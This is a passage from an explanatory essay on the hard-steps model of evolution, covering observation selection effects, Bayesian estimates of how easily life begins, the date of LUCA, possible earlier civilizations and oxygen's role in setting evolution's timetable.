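The timing of hard steps gives some independent support for the idea that the last stretch of human evolution was mostly easy. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last one happened in our own species, the other four would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million would be only about half a percent. The timing also allows only a small number of hard steps in total, which rules out hundreds of separate lucky improvements to the brain. Both results assume that catastrophes don't undo completed steps.

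### Abilities outside our own ancestry

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to test the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level artificial intelligence because blind evolution produced human intelligence. The observer filter weakens that argument, since we would find that evolution had produced us even if intelligence like ours evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

The selection effect also applies to abilities that our ancestors needed, such as tool use, but nothing guarantees that we will find them in crows.

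Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by listening for echoes. Suppose we start with two equally likely theories, one that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers like us, and the other that it evolves on all of them. Humans don't need echolocation, so finding it on Earth favours the second theory by 100 to one.

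Similar reasoning applies to intelligent animals. Suppose that, among all animals outside our own line, brains as capable as a crow's take 10 billion years on average to evolve. We would then expect 0.05 origins in 500 million years, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 50,000. If crows, elephants and octopuses evolved their abilities independently, such a long average wait is very implausible.

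They may have had help from a shared inheritance. All three descend from an animal that already had neurons, which appear to have evolved only once. A less visible, lucky feature of the early nervous system could also have made intelligence possible for every animal that inherited it, much as all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that an earlier common ancestor already had.

The lineages of all these animals also lived through the same events. In some older estimates from fossils, brain size on land increased little during the age of dinosaurs and rapidly after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If intelligence on land had to wait for an impact of the right size, the brains of crows and elephants depended on the same accident as ours. Octopuses are a better test because the impact probably affected the sea differently, but their soft bodies leave little evidence of when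 their brains grew.

Shulman and Bostrom also question whether these animals' brains could be scaled up. An octopus's brain might be a dead end, like chess programs, which beat every human player but use methods that don't easily extend to other kinds of thinking. The evidence from other animals therefore makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals was very hard, but we can't infer from it how hard it was to get from there to a civilization.

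### The first to arrive finds itself alone

If that last stretch was easy, we might expect a second technological species on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans have caused many extinctions and occupied the niche of dominant tool user worldwide. If technological species usually do this, nearly all of them will be the only one on their planet, however easily such species evolve.

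The lack of a second technological species would be weak evidence that such species rarely evolve, even if humans had not interfered with other animals. If technological species evolved every 10 million years on average, the chance of another one appearing in the 300,000 years since ours did would be about 3 percent. There have been roughly 2 billion years in which a rival to eukaryotes could have evolved, so their apparent uniqueness is much stronger evidence than ours.

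Pre-emption might fail if most intelligent species had no way to make things, but most of the known candidates could handle tools. Crows have beaks, elephants have trunks and octopuses have arms, though dolphins have nothing like hands.

Carter noticed a related selection effect in 1983. As far as he knew, no organism had evolved freely turning wheels, so he inferred that wheels would probably take at least the age of the Earth to evolve. (Many bacteria swim with rotating filaments, but no animal rolls on wheels.) He pointed out that this inference could be wrong if creatures with wheels would have been such dangerous competitors that intelligent life was less likely to evolve alongside them. Observers would then tend to live on planets where wheels had not evolved, even if wheels were easy to evolve.

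Carter called this possibility "admittedly implausible" for wheels, but it is much more plausible for technology. A technological species that arose 100 million years ago and lasted would probably have prevented ours from evolving. Our existence therefore partly guarantees that no such species preceded us, but not that we appeared so late.

### Half a billion years of animals

Watson counts humans among the hard steps because, as far as he can see, a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Dinosaurs dominated the land for about 135 million years without leaving any sign of a technological species. Watson is applying Carter's timing argument to a single step.

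In the one-step model from earlier, suppose that a technological species became possible 500 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion years, so that a third of the window has passed.

| Average wait | Relative likelihood of our arrival date | Chance of success within the window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million years | 0.001 | nearly 100% |
| 100 million years | 0.10 | nearly 100% |
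| 500 million years | 1.16 | 95% |
| 1 billion years | 1.17 | 78% |
| 1 trillion years | 1.00 | 0.15% |

Watson's argument works well against the idea that animals usually produce a technological species within 50 million years. It favours a hard step over an average wait of 100 million years by about ten to one. But if the average wait is 500 million years, our arrival date is slightly more likely than if the step is hard, and nearly all planets with animals like Earth's would produce a technological species. The evidence against an easy step is also weaker if brains like ours need more oxygen than the air held for much of the time since animals appeared, because the wait would have started later.

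Some kinds of difficulty may also leave no trace in the timing of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear shuts out the rest. If only one design in a thousand can be built up into human-level intelligence, 999 planets in a thousand will never produce observers. On the remaining planet, evolution would proceed at an ordinary pace, and the dates of its steps would give no sign that anything unlikely had happened.

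### Language as a bottleneck

Prokopenko and colleagues propose that the hardest steps are the origins of two codes, the genetic code and symbolic language. They call each origin an algorithmic bottleneck, a stage at which a code and its interpreter must develop together.

Their definition requires symbols that stand for something else, machinery that can interpret the symbols, and a loop through which the symbols help to build or maintain that machinery. Genes meet all three conditions, because they encode the molecules that read genes. On their account, language does too. Words are useful only to listeners who share the rules for interpreting them, and people learn and refine many of those rules by using language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so a half-formed system is easy to lose.

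Language also depends on cooperation, which can break down in a similar way. Prokopenko and colleagues use the stag hunt, a standard problem from game theory. Suppose two hunters who go after a stag together get four units of food each, and anyone who hunts hares always gets three. A stag hunter whose partner doesn't turn up gets nothing. Hunting stags is then the better choice only if partners turn up more than three-quarters of the time. A group above this threshold will tend towards full cooperation, and a group below it will give up on stags.

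Better communication makes partners more reliable, and successful hunts encourage better communication. But misunderstandings can destroy trust, and without trust there is less reason to develop a shared language. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance could throw a population off course even after it has made progress, so only a narrow range of paths leads to language.

Prokopenko and colleagues describe honey bees as a borderline case. A returning bee dances to show others where to find food they can't see, which is a minimal kind of symbolic communication. But bees can't put one message inside another, say that something is not the case or leave a record that others can revise. Birds and whales combine their calls in ways that look increasingly like language. Prokopenko and colleagues see these species as lineages that came close to the threshold and were then diverted.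 The same observations would also fit if the path were easy but other animals had travelled only part of it, or if most animals gained nothing by going further.

The proposal, offered as a conjecture, gives a plausible reason why language might be hard to evolve but doesn't estimate how long it usually takes. Early humans lived in many separate groups for hundreds of thousands of years. Even if each group was unlikely to get past the threshold, a single success could have spread to the rest. To count language as a hard step, we would need to know how often a group succeeds, which the model doesn't estimate.

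They also deny that an early or single success would show that the threshold was easy to cross. A lineage that doesn't cross it may become committed to another way of communicating and lose its chance. Where language does evolve, it could evolve quickly, as in the case of a lucky nervous system. If they are right, the dates can't be used to argue either that language is easy or that it is hard.

### Could there have been an earlier civilization?

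We have assumed so far that no technological species came before us. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether we would know if one had. They named the idea after the intelligent reptiles in *Doctor Who*. They considered only industrial civilizations on land between about 400 million and 4 million years ago.

They concluded that we would probably not find any objects or skeletons. Cities cover less than 1 percent of Earth's surface, and very little land survives from so long ago. We have only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so a species that had existed only as long as ours could easily be missing from the fossil record. Our own industrial age will probably appear in ocean sediments as a layer a few centimetres thick.

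That layer will contain chemical evidence of warming, extinctions and burned carbon, but natural events have left similar evidence. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the planet by 5 to 7 degrees, and the changes in the rocks resemble those that Schmidt and Frank expect us to leave. Volcanic activity explains that event well, and Schmidt and Frank "strongly doubt" that an earlier industrial civilization existed.

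Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, is more confident that we would have noticed an earlier technological species. He thinks a species with an effect on the planet like ours would probably have left a distinct layer in rocks from the past few hundred million years, although erosion and plate tectonics would have destroyed most older evidence. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues instead that we would not know about earlier technological episodes.

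If Schmidt and Frank are right, we know only that at least one technological species has lived on Earth. If we had a 10 percent chance of finding evidence of an earlier civilization, finding none would reduce the odds that it existed by only a tenth. This weakens Watson's argument, because short-lived civilizations could have existed undetected during those 500 million years. But as with extinct clades, the lack of evidence isn't a sign that the step was easy.

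The ancestors of an earlier species that built a civilization would be easier to detect than the civilization itself. Hominins existed for millions of years before industry began, and they left stone tools and the fossils of many related species. Schmidt and Frank suggest looking for earlier animals with large brains and complex social lives that might have led to a civilization. No known animal from before the hominins had a brain of human proportions, which is modest evidence that we were the first to build one.

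Old sediments could hold better evidence. Schmidt and Frank suggest looking for plastics and other synthetic chemicals, although nobody knows how long these would last. A large nuclear war could also have left plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 81 million years and no known natural source other than exploding stars. A layer of it in rocks from the age of the dinosaurs, with no sign that a star had exploded nearby, would be strong evidence that a technological species had evolved on Earth twice.

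## The origin of life: what an early start and a single tree show

The origin of life, or abiogenesis, had to come before any other step, and it seems to have happened soon after it became possible. If five hard steps share a window of 5.6 billion years, the first should take about 930 million years on average. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, the oldest undisputed fossils are nearly 3.5 billion years old, and less certain evidence suggests life existed 4.1 or 4.2 billion years ago. Many scientists have inferred from this early start that life begins easily on planets like the early Earth.

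Observation selection weakens this inference, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life began early enough for us to evolve. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives an example in which evolution always needs about 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to a species that can date fossils, and Earth will stay habitable for another 0.9 billion. Life then had to begin by 2.8 billion years ago for such a species to evolve. However rarely life begins, everyone on such a planet will find that it began within the first 1.6 billion years.

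If the origin of life is a hard step, life on those planets is equally likely to have begun at any time in the 1.6 billion years. The chance that it began in the first 0.7 billion, as it did on Earth if structures in Greenland rocks are fossils, is 44 percent. If life starts easily, the chance is close to 100 percent. The early start therefore favours an easy origin by only 2.3 to one.

### A lottery with a hidden assumption

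The astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis tried to measure the strength of this evidence. Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, imagined gamblers who buy one lottery ticket a day and have an unknown chance $q$ of winning each time. We meet a gambler chosen at random from those who won within $N$ days, and learn that he had won by day $n$. The likelihood of $q$ is

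$$L(q)=\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{1-(1-q)^N}.$$

The winners are the planets where life arose, and the denominator corrects for the fact that we must live on one of them. A "day" is the longest time life could have taken to appear on Earth, which Lineweaver and Davis put at about 600 million years. If life has a 30 percent chance of arising in each such period, then 32 percent of the planets that have life by Earth's present age got it in the first period. If the chance is 3 percent, only 14 percent did. An early start therefore favours the higher chance by 2.3 to one.

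They concluded with 95 percent confidence that life arises on more than 13 percent of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years. To get this figure, they assumed that life could have taken up to two periods instead of one, so the likelihood is $1/(2-q)$. This likelihood only doubles as $q$ rises from 0 to 1, which is too little to support such a confident conclusion.

The confidence came from the prior, which gave equal probability to every value of $q$ between 0 and 1. Before looking at any evidence, someone with this prior is 95 percent sure that $q$ is above 5 percent, and therefore that life arises within two periods on more than 9.75 percent of planets. The early start of life on Earth raised that lower limit from 9.75 to 13 percent.

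Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, identified the problem. A uniform prior treats a value of $q$ between 0.49 and 0.51 as exactly as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, and almost ignores values like one in a million. He worked with the average wait $\mu$ instead. If life began at time $t$ and the present is $t_0$, the likelihood is

$$L(\mu)=\frac{e^{-t/\mu}}{\mu\,(1-e^{-t_0/\mu})}.$$

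With $t$ at 250 million years and $t_0$ at 4.3 billion, the likelihood peaks at an average wait $\mu$ of about 250 million years. For longer waits it falls to about a sixth of the peak and stays level. The uniform prior on $q$ is equivalent to a prior on $\mu$ that falls as $1/\mu^2$. With periods of 600 million years, it gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the average wait is longer than 600 billion years. Brewer thought we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see an early start if life were extremely rare.

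Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, made the same criticism and added a minimum time for evolution. The odds in favour of a very fast origin over a very slow one are roughly $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$, where $\Delta t_1$ is the longest time life could have taken to appear and $\Delta t_2$ is the time within which it had to appear for us to be here now. If life appeared within 200 million years and evolution needs at least a billion, the odds are 15 to one. If life took up to 800 million years and evolution needs at least 3.1 billion, the odds are 1.1 to one.

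Spiegel and Turner also compared three priors using the more favourable of these cases. A prior uniform in the rate makes life common and one uniform in the wait makes it rare, almost regardless of the evidence. A log-uniform prior responds more to the evidence. When they let the average wait range from a million to a trillion years, the evidence lowered the probability that it exceeds a billion years from a half to about a tenth. They also found that allowing longer waits makes it more probable that life is extremely rare.

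Lineweaver and Davis had recognized a different limitation. The impacts that battered the young Earth may have supplied heat and chemical energy that life needed to begin. If so, life might begin early on every planet where it begins at all. For instance, if life could begin only in the first 300 million years after the oceans formed, then even if its origin were a hard step, it would happen in the first 200 million years on two-thirds of the planets where it happened.

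### Life and intelligence in one model

Spiegel and Turner had to choose a minimum time for evolution. Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) treats that time as another unknown. In his model, life begins at a constant rate, and intelligence then appears at a second constant rate. Both events must happen within the habitable window $T$, and we know roughly when each happened on Earth.

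The result is often described as odds that life starts quickly, so it matters what Kipping compared. Let $t$ be the time between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life. His fast hypothesis is that the average wait for life is much shorter than $t$. He defines the slow hypothesis as a wait much longer than $t$, but his formula takes the limit in which the wait is also much longer than the whole habitable window, so the slow hypothesis is that life is a hard step. In both cases he assumes that intelligence is slow. The odds in favour of the fast hypothesis are

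$$\frac{T}{2t}.$$

The formula follows from the mathematics of hard steps. Let $A$ be the time from the first oceans to the present, 4.404 billion years.

If both the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence are slow, there are two hard steps, and any observers who arrive should tend to arrive late. The probability density for arriving at time $A$ in a window of length $T$ is then $2A/T^2$, compared with $1/T$ if only intelligence is slow. With a window of 5.304 billion years, our late arrival favours a slow origin of life by a factor of $2A/T$, or 1.66.

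The early start has the opposite effect. Given our date of arrival, a slow origin was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $A$, so the chance that it fell before $t$ is $t/A$. A fast origin was certain to fall before $t$. Combining the two pieces of evidence gives

$$\frac{A}{t}\times\frac{T}{2A}=\frac{T}{2t}.$$

If the earliest evidence of life is 3.7 billion years old, $t$ is 0.7 billion years and the odds are $5.304/1.4$, or 3.8 to one. If LUCA, the last common ancestor of all living organisms, lived 4.2 billion years ago, $t$ is 0.204 billion years and the odds are 13 to one. Kipping called the second result strong evidence, the conventional term for odds above ten to one. Crossing that threshold matters little, because starting from even odds, carbon evidence from 4.1 billion years ago had already raised the probability of a fast origin to 90 percent, and the LUCA date raises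 it only to 93 percent.

Kipping shows that the odds of 13 to one don't depend much on the other dates. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9, the odds rise to 15 to one. Even if an unknown civilization had arisen in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, the odds would be at least 10 to one for any length of habitable window. He also proves that no assumption about how quickly intelligence evolves would lower the odds. If life usually started slowly but intelligence followed quickly, life would probably have started shortly before we arrived, and evidence of life from 4 billion years ago would be even more surprising.

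The minimum applies only if everything between the first cell and civilization is a single step. With $k$ hard steps after the origin of life, a slow origin would be the earliest of $k$ dates scattered at random before $A$. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-t/A)^k}\times\frac{kT}{(k+1)A},$$

which is roughly $T/((k+1)t)$ when $t$ is small. The table gives the odds in favour of a fast origin.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | 1 later hard step | 4 later hard steps | 10 later hard steps |
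|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible fossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Carbon in a zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Estimated date of LUCA | 4.2 | 13 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

Someone who thinks the other four common candidates are all hard steps should therefore expect life to originate early even if its origin is hard too. For them, the LUCA date favors an easy origin by less than 6 to one, and the undisputed fossils hardly favor it at all. In a comment on Lineweaver and Davis's paper, Flambaum similarly argued that we should expect a rapid origin if about ten crucial steps separate the simplest life from humans, and that it gives almost no information about the chance of life on other planets.

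The odds also leave out moderate rates. If life took a billion years on average to begin, it would arise on more than 99 percent of planets with a window like Earth's, so it would not be a hard step. If we assume one later hard step and use the LUCA date, this hypothesis fits the evidence 4.4 times worse than the fast one and about three times better than the slow one.

### Why very slow rates remain possible

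Brewer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the early start of life does not rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is. Their likelihood function is consistent with the strong evidence Kipping found for the fast hypothesis. They use the single-step likelihood given earlier, which levels off at low rates and falls only when life would probably arise nowhere at all. An average wait of a trillion years therefore fits the evidence as well as one of a trillion trillion. Kipping's odds of 13 to one measure how much better the fast hypothesis fits than any of these slow ones, not how probable the slow ones were to begin with.

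To see how much this matters, we can combine Kipping's model and the LUCA date with a log-uniform prior on the average wait for life to begin, with a minimum of a million years. If the maximum is $10^{20}$ years, at which life would begin about once in a galaxy like ours, the evidence lowers the chance that the average wait exceeds a trillion years from 57 percent to 18 percent. If the maximum is $10^{31}$ years, or about once in the observable universe, the chance falls from 76 percent to 34 percent. Someone with this second prior can accept Kipping's odds in full and still think there is a one in three chance that life arises on fewer than one in 200 planets like Earth.

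Kipping tried to avoid choosing a longest wait by putting a prior directly on the fraction of planets where life succeeds. His prior favours fractions near 0 and near 1 equally. But it gives all fractions below one in a million a combined probability of only about 1 in 1,600, so it almost excludes extremely rare life. This prior doesn't affect his odds, but it does affect any final probability calculated from it.

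If we know only that life began before $t$, Brewer and colleagues' formula gives odds of $T/t$, twice Kipping's. They assume that a planet has the same number of observers however late its life began, which they accept may be unrealistic. If intelligence is a hard step, planets where life began early have more time to produce it. This makes an early start more common among observers and halves the odds.

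A good theory of how life began would let us calculate the rate without these priors. Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, made a rough attempt. He estimated that assembling a simple cell needs about a billion bits of information, or about two bits a year over 500 million years. He also estimated that the early Earth's chemistry could supply around 100 bits a second if every useful molecule contributed. By these figures, a cell could form in that time if even a billionth of the information were retained. But nobody knows what fraction was retained, and Endres still regards the barriers to a first cell as formidable.

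### Does life on Earth count as old evidence?

So far the argument has used the date of life's origin. Carter held that the existence of life on Earth is neutral evidence about whether life is common or rare, because observers will find life on their own planet either way. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks this is a mistake about *old evidence*, the philosophers' term for facts known before a theory is tested.

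If a coin has landed heads three times, we should judge whether it is fair by asking how probable that result was before the flips, not by giving it a probability of 1 because it has already happened. Whitmire says we should assess life on Earth in the same way, from when Earth was a typical lifeless planet. Life was much more likely to arise there if life arises easily. He defines a hard origin as one that takes, on average, much longer than the habitable window, so it had less than a one in ten chance of happening on Earth, while an easy origin had a chance close to 1. Life on Earth therefore favours an easy origin by more than ten to one.

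Whitmire is right that facts we already know can be evidence, but Carter's argument depends on whether we could have observed anything else, not on how long we have known the fact. Someone who flips a coin three times can see tails, whereas nobody can observe that their own planet never had life.

In a different coin experiment, a machine flips identical coins three times in each of a thousand rooms, and wakes the sleeper in a room only if all three flips land heads. If the coins are fair, about 125 people wake up, and if they have two heads, all thousand do. Everyone who wakes up sees three heads in either case. The heads are new information to you when you wake up, but whether they are evidence about the coins is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption they favour neither theory, and under the self-indication assumption they favour two-headed coins by eight to one. Whitmire's conclusion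 follows if we accept self-indication, which he mentions as a separate and controversial argument, but the treatment of old evidence can't settle the dispute between the two assumptions.

Whitmire's closest analogy is your own conception. If your parents had an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, you can be 99 percent sure that they didn't use it. This is correct, since the world contains couples of both kinds and most children come from those who didn't use contraception, so a random child would draw the same conclusion. But the ease of abiogenesis is supposed to be the same on all Earth-like planets, so there is no mix of easy and hard planets to sample from. Whitmire also gives a version in which conception is either easy or hard for all humans, and you don't know which. That version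 matches the origin of life well, but it raises the same dispute about whether your existence is evidence.

His ten to one also understates what his method implies, because it comes from his definition of a hard origin as one with less than a one in ten chance on Earth. If a hard origin instead means that life arises on one planet in $10^{20}$, the same method favours an easy origin by $10^{20}$ to one, and we could be practically certain that life is common without examining another planet. Many people reject the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning because it leads to conclusions like this.

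Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's treatment of old evidence but reach a much weaker conclusion. They consider all the planets in the observable universe instead of only Earth. If a theory predicts $n$ communicating civilizations there on average, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$. Our existence then excludes, with 95 percent confidence, only theories for which $n$ is below 0.051. With $2\times10^{22}$ stars, the chance that a given star has such a civilization could be as low as about one in $4\times10^{23}$. Brewer and colleagues found much the same factor starting from different principles.

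Assessing the evidence from before life arose can therefore give either result. The chance that life would arise on this particular planet depends strongly on how easily life starts, while the chance that it would arise somewhere hardly depends on this unless life is extraordinarily rare. We have singled out this planet because life arose on it, so asking whether life would arise somewhere is the safer way to avoid selection effects.

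Baak and Snoek draw a more hopeful conclusion from their limit. In their version of an earlier study, 26 percent of the prior probability was on theories that predict fewer than one civilization in the observable universe. Excluding everything below the limit reduces this to 2.4 percent. But the size of the drop reflects the shape of the prior as much as the evidence, because most of that 26 percent was on theories far below the limit, some of which predict fewer than one civilization in $10^{100}$ galaxies. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, also found that one origin of life sets only a weak lower limit on its probability. They add that even a large number of habitable planets wouldn't by itself make life common.

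### LUCA was not the first organism

The strongest odds in favor of an easy origin depend on when LUCA lived. In 2024, Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated that it lived 4.2 billion years ago. They compared genes that had duplicated before LUCA, and used microbial fossils and chemical traces to calibrate how fast the genes changed.

LUCA is the root of the surviving tree, so its date is only the latest time life could have begun. According to Endres' summary of the work, LUCA lived without oxygen and had a metabolism like that of modern microbes. It already had an enzyme for making the cell's fuel and parts of an immune system that modern bacteria use against viruses, and it lived in an ecosystem with other microbes. The first cell must have been much simpler and lived earlier, perhaps using RNA where modern cells use DNA.

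A complex LUCA makes a very early date harder to accept, because more evolution has to fit between the first oceans and LUCA. Moody's date leaves about 200 million years for that evolution. If the new estimate of 4.36 billion years ago for the collision that formed the Moon is right, there were at most 160 million years, and the planet had to cool during part of that time. By Kipping's formula, the shorter time would increase the odds in favour of a fast origin, but it should also increase our doubts about the date.

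The date is contested for other reasons too. It is about 700 million years older than the oldest undisputed fossils, so the clock extrapolates well beyond any evidence that could check it. If genes changed faster in early organisms than in later ones, the estimate will be too old. Kipping warns that the estimate is recent and may not stand up to scrutiny. Using the younger end of its range, 4.09 billion years, lowers the odds from 13 to one to 8.4 to one. If the date is discarded and the fossils are the best evidence, the odds return to between 3 and 4 to one.

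### What lost origins would change

All known organisms use almost the same genetic code and make proteins in the same way, which is strong evidence that they share an ancestor. But Raup and Valentine's model showed that ten separate origins of life early on could easily leave only one surviving family. Origins whose descendants all died out would affect each argument about abiogenesis differently.

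The timing argument concerns the first origin of life that lasted. If earlier origins were lost, life starts more easily than the timing suggests, but the chance that a planet ends up with life is unchanged. Lineweaver and Davis note that large impacts could have sterilized Earth several times, wiping out any earlier life, before the life that survived began.

If the oldest traces of life came from a separate origin that left no descendants, they wouldn't date our own line. The carbon in the 4.1-billion-year-old zircon might be such a trace. We would then have to move the start of our line to a later date, which by itself would weaken the evidence for an easy origin. But life would also have begun twice on one planet, which would be much stronger evidence that it begins easily.

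The single tree is some evidence against the fast hypothesis. If life starts every 50 million years on average, we should expect about 84 further origins in the past 4.2 billion years. Let $q$ now be the chance that a later origin has left living descendants that biologists would have recognized. The chance that biologists know of no later origin is then $e^{-84q}$. If $q$ is 3 percent, this is about 8 percent, which cancels the 13-to-one odds from the LUCA date. If $q$ is one in a thousand, it is 92 percent, and the single tree makes almost no difference.

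The lower value seems more realistic, because existing microbes, and later oxygen, would have stopped most new kinds of life from becoming established. The single tree is therefore poor evidence that life is hard to start, though it is better evidence that new life could not often establish itself alongside existing life.

Lost origins don't affect Carter's neutrality argument, since our existence requires one lasting origin and is equally compatible with a hundred lost ones.

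### What a second origin would prove

Our existence guaranteed one origin of life, but it didn't guarantee another, so a second origin would be free of the selection effect. Spiegel and Turner worked out what finding one on Mars would show. If life begins at a rate $\lambda$ and Mars was habitable for a period $\Delta t$, the likelihood from Earth's evidence has to be multiplied by

$$1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}.$$

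For slow rates this is approximately $\lambda\,\Delta t$, which shrinks in proportion to the rate. The combined likelihood therefore no longer levels off at low rates, and very low rates become implausible. If life had 500 million years to start on Mars and the average wait for life is a trillion years, the chance of it starting there was one in 2,000. With the widest prior used above, the probability of an average wait longer than a trillion years would fall from 34 percent to below one in 100,000.

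The calculation requires that Martian life began independently. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and *Does life's rapid appearance imply a Martian origin?* discusses whether our own ancestors arrived this way. In that case, Martian organisms with our genetic code would share our origin. Martian life with a completely different way of storing genetic information would be good evidence of a separate origin. So would proteins built from right-handed amino acids, but left-handed ones would prove little, because life with a separate origin might have had an even chance of using them.

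Using the LUCA date, Kipping estimates that if life began on Mars and spread here, the early start would favour a fast origin by about 9 to one. He considers a journey from another star much less plausible, because he calculates that an interstellar object hits Earth only about once every 200 million years. Nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have seeded Earth in time.

A separate origin would be easier to establish on an icy moon such as Europa or Enceladus, which have oceans under their ice. Much less rock travels between Earth and the outer solar system than between Earth and Mars, so life there would be less likely to share an ancestor with life on Earth. Life there would also show that it can begin in the dark, without land or a warm surface, and many more worlds might then be suitable. But if the rate of abiogenesis depends strongly on the environment, an origin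 there would tell us less about the rate on planets like Earth.

Organisms from a second tree of life could also be living on Earth unnoticed. Biologists usually find new microbes by searching for genes that all known life shares, which would miss organisms with different genes or none. They would also have to show that any strange microbe wasn't from a branch of our own tree that split off before LUCA. A different genetic code might not be enough to prove this, since our own ancestors may have used several codes before one replaced the others.

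Two origins of life on Earth would show that life begins easily here, but this might not be true of other planets. Spiegel and Turner point out that if the rate at which life begins varies from planet to planet, observers will tend to live where it is unusually high. A second origin on Earth could then be a sign that Earth is unusually favourable. Mars and the icy moons are better samples because our existence didn't require life to begin easily there.

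Finding no life on Mars would also be informative, if Mars was once suitable for it. Under the fast hypothesis with an average wait of 50 million years, the chance that Mars stayed lifeless through 500 million habitable years is about one in 22,000. With an average wait of 200 million years, it is 8 percent. It would be hard to show that Mars never had life, since early organisms may have died out and left few traces. But if its ancient lake beds and deep rocks continued to show no sign of life, that could reverse the odds that Kipping derives from Earth's early start.

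## Whether Earth's environment set the timetable

An easy origin of life on Earth wouldn't explain why intelligent life took another four billion years to appear. Carter thought some later steps were so improbable that almost every planet becomes uninhabitable before they all occur. The rival explanation is that those steps were fairly likely but couldn't happen until Earth's surface had changed enough.

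Carter's argument rules out the possibility that Earth's environment set the timetable. It assumes that nothing would have delayed evolution on Earth if it were intrinsically fast, and that the time evolution needs is unrelated to the lifetime of the star. But geologists can point to a cause of delay, since the air held too little oxygen for people to breathe for most of Earth's history.

### Waiting for oxygen

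Mills and colleagues propose a model with no hard steps. Each candidate step has its own window, which opens when global conditions first allow the new kind of organism to evolve and survive, and the step then happens without needing great luck. On this view, humans evolved late because global conditions did not allow it earlier.

Their main evidence is the history of oxygen. The air had almost none before the Great Oxidation. For more than a billion years afterwards, oxygen was probably at least 1 to 10 percent of today's level, although some estimates are as low as 0.05 percent. It settled near its modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

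| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had that much | When the step had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001 to 0.4 percent | From 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago | By 1.75 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1 to 1 percent | Disputed | By a little under 600 million years ago |
| Humans | 53 to 59 percent | From 420 to 400 million years ago | By 300,000 years ago |
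| Industry based on fire | 88 percent | From about the same time | In the last few centuries |

The minimum oxygen level for eukaryotes is what cells need for respiration and for making sterols, both of which the last eukaryotic common ancestor could probably do. The minimum for humans is based on the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thinnest. The minimum for industry is the lowest level at which a fire will light and keep burning in the open. By these estimates, people could have breathed the air for only the last 9 percent of Earth's history, whereas Carter's calculation treats all of that history as available.

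Oxygen can't explain the dates of the first two candidates, the origin of life and oxygenic photosynthesis, because both came before there was oxygen in the air. For the origin of life, Mills and colleagues point to the first oceans and the end of sterilizing impacts, which leave a window of 200 to 800 million years before the earliest evidence of life they accept. For oxygenic photosynthesis, they consider temperature. Isotopes in some ancient rocks suggest that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, which is about the limit for living cyanobacteria. But many climate models put the early Earth between 0 and 40°C. If those models are right, something else, such as a shortage of land and fresh water, would have to explain the date.

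Mills and colleagues say they have built a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it, and they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They accept that their five candidate steps are spaced roughly evenly, with gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, as the hard-steps model predicts. A suitable environment only removes an obstacle, so it can explain why a step didn't happen earlier but not how it happened.

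### What oxygen leaves unexplained

Our species appeared about 400 million years after the air became reliably breathable. A wait this long, like the 500 million years since animals appeared, is very unlikely if a technological species takes only 50 million years on average to evolve. If the average is 400 million years, our timing is unremarkable, and if Earth stays suitable for another billion years, 97 percent of planets like it would produce such a species while they remained suitable.

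The model therefore requires steps that take a few hundred million years once conditions allow them. These steps are slow but still easy in Carter's sense. Eukaryotes fit this pattern, since their oldest uncontested fossils date from 450 to 650 million years after the Great Oxidation.

It is less clear whether a lack of oxygen delayed the evolution of animals. By some estimates, the air had enough oxygen for them by the middle of the Proterozoic, hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils, in which case oxygen explains little of the delay. By others, it reached the threshold only around the time they evolved. The threshold is also uncertain, because biologists infer it from animals alive today. In one experiment, yeast that grows in many-celled clusters evolved much larger clusters both without oxygen and at 72 percent of today's level, but its clusters stayed close to their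 original size at 27 percent. Moderate oxygen levels may therefore hinder the evolution of large bodies. Mills and colleagues doubt that this applies directly to animals, whose single-celled ancestors probably had whip-like flagella that could have driven oxygen-bearing water through a colony.

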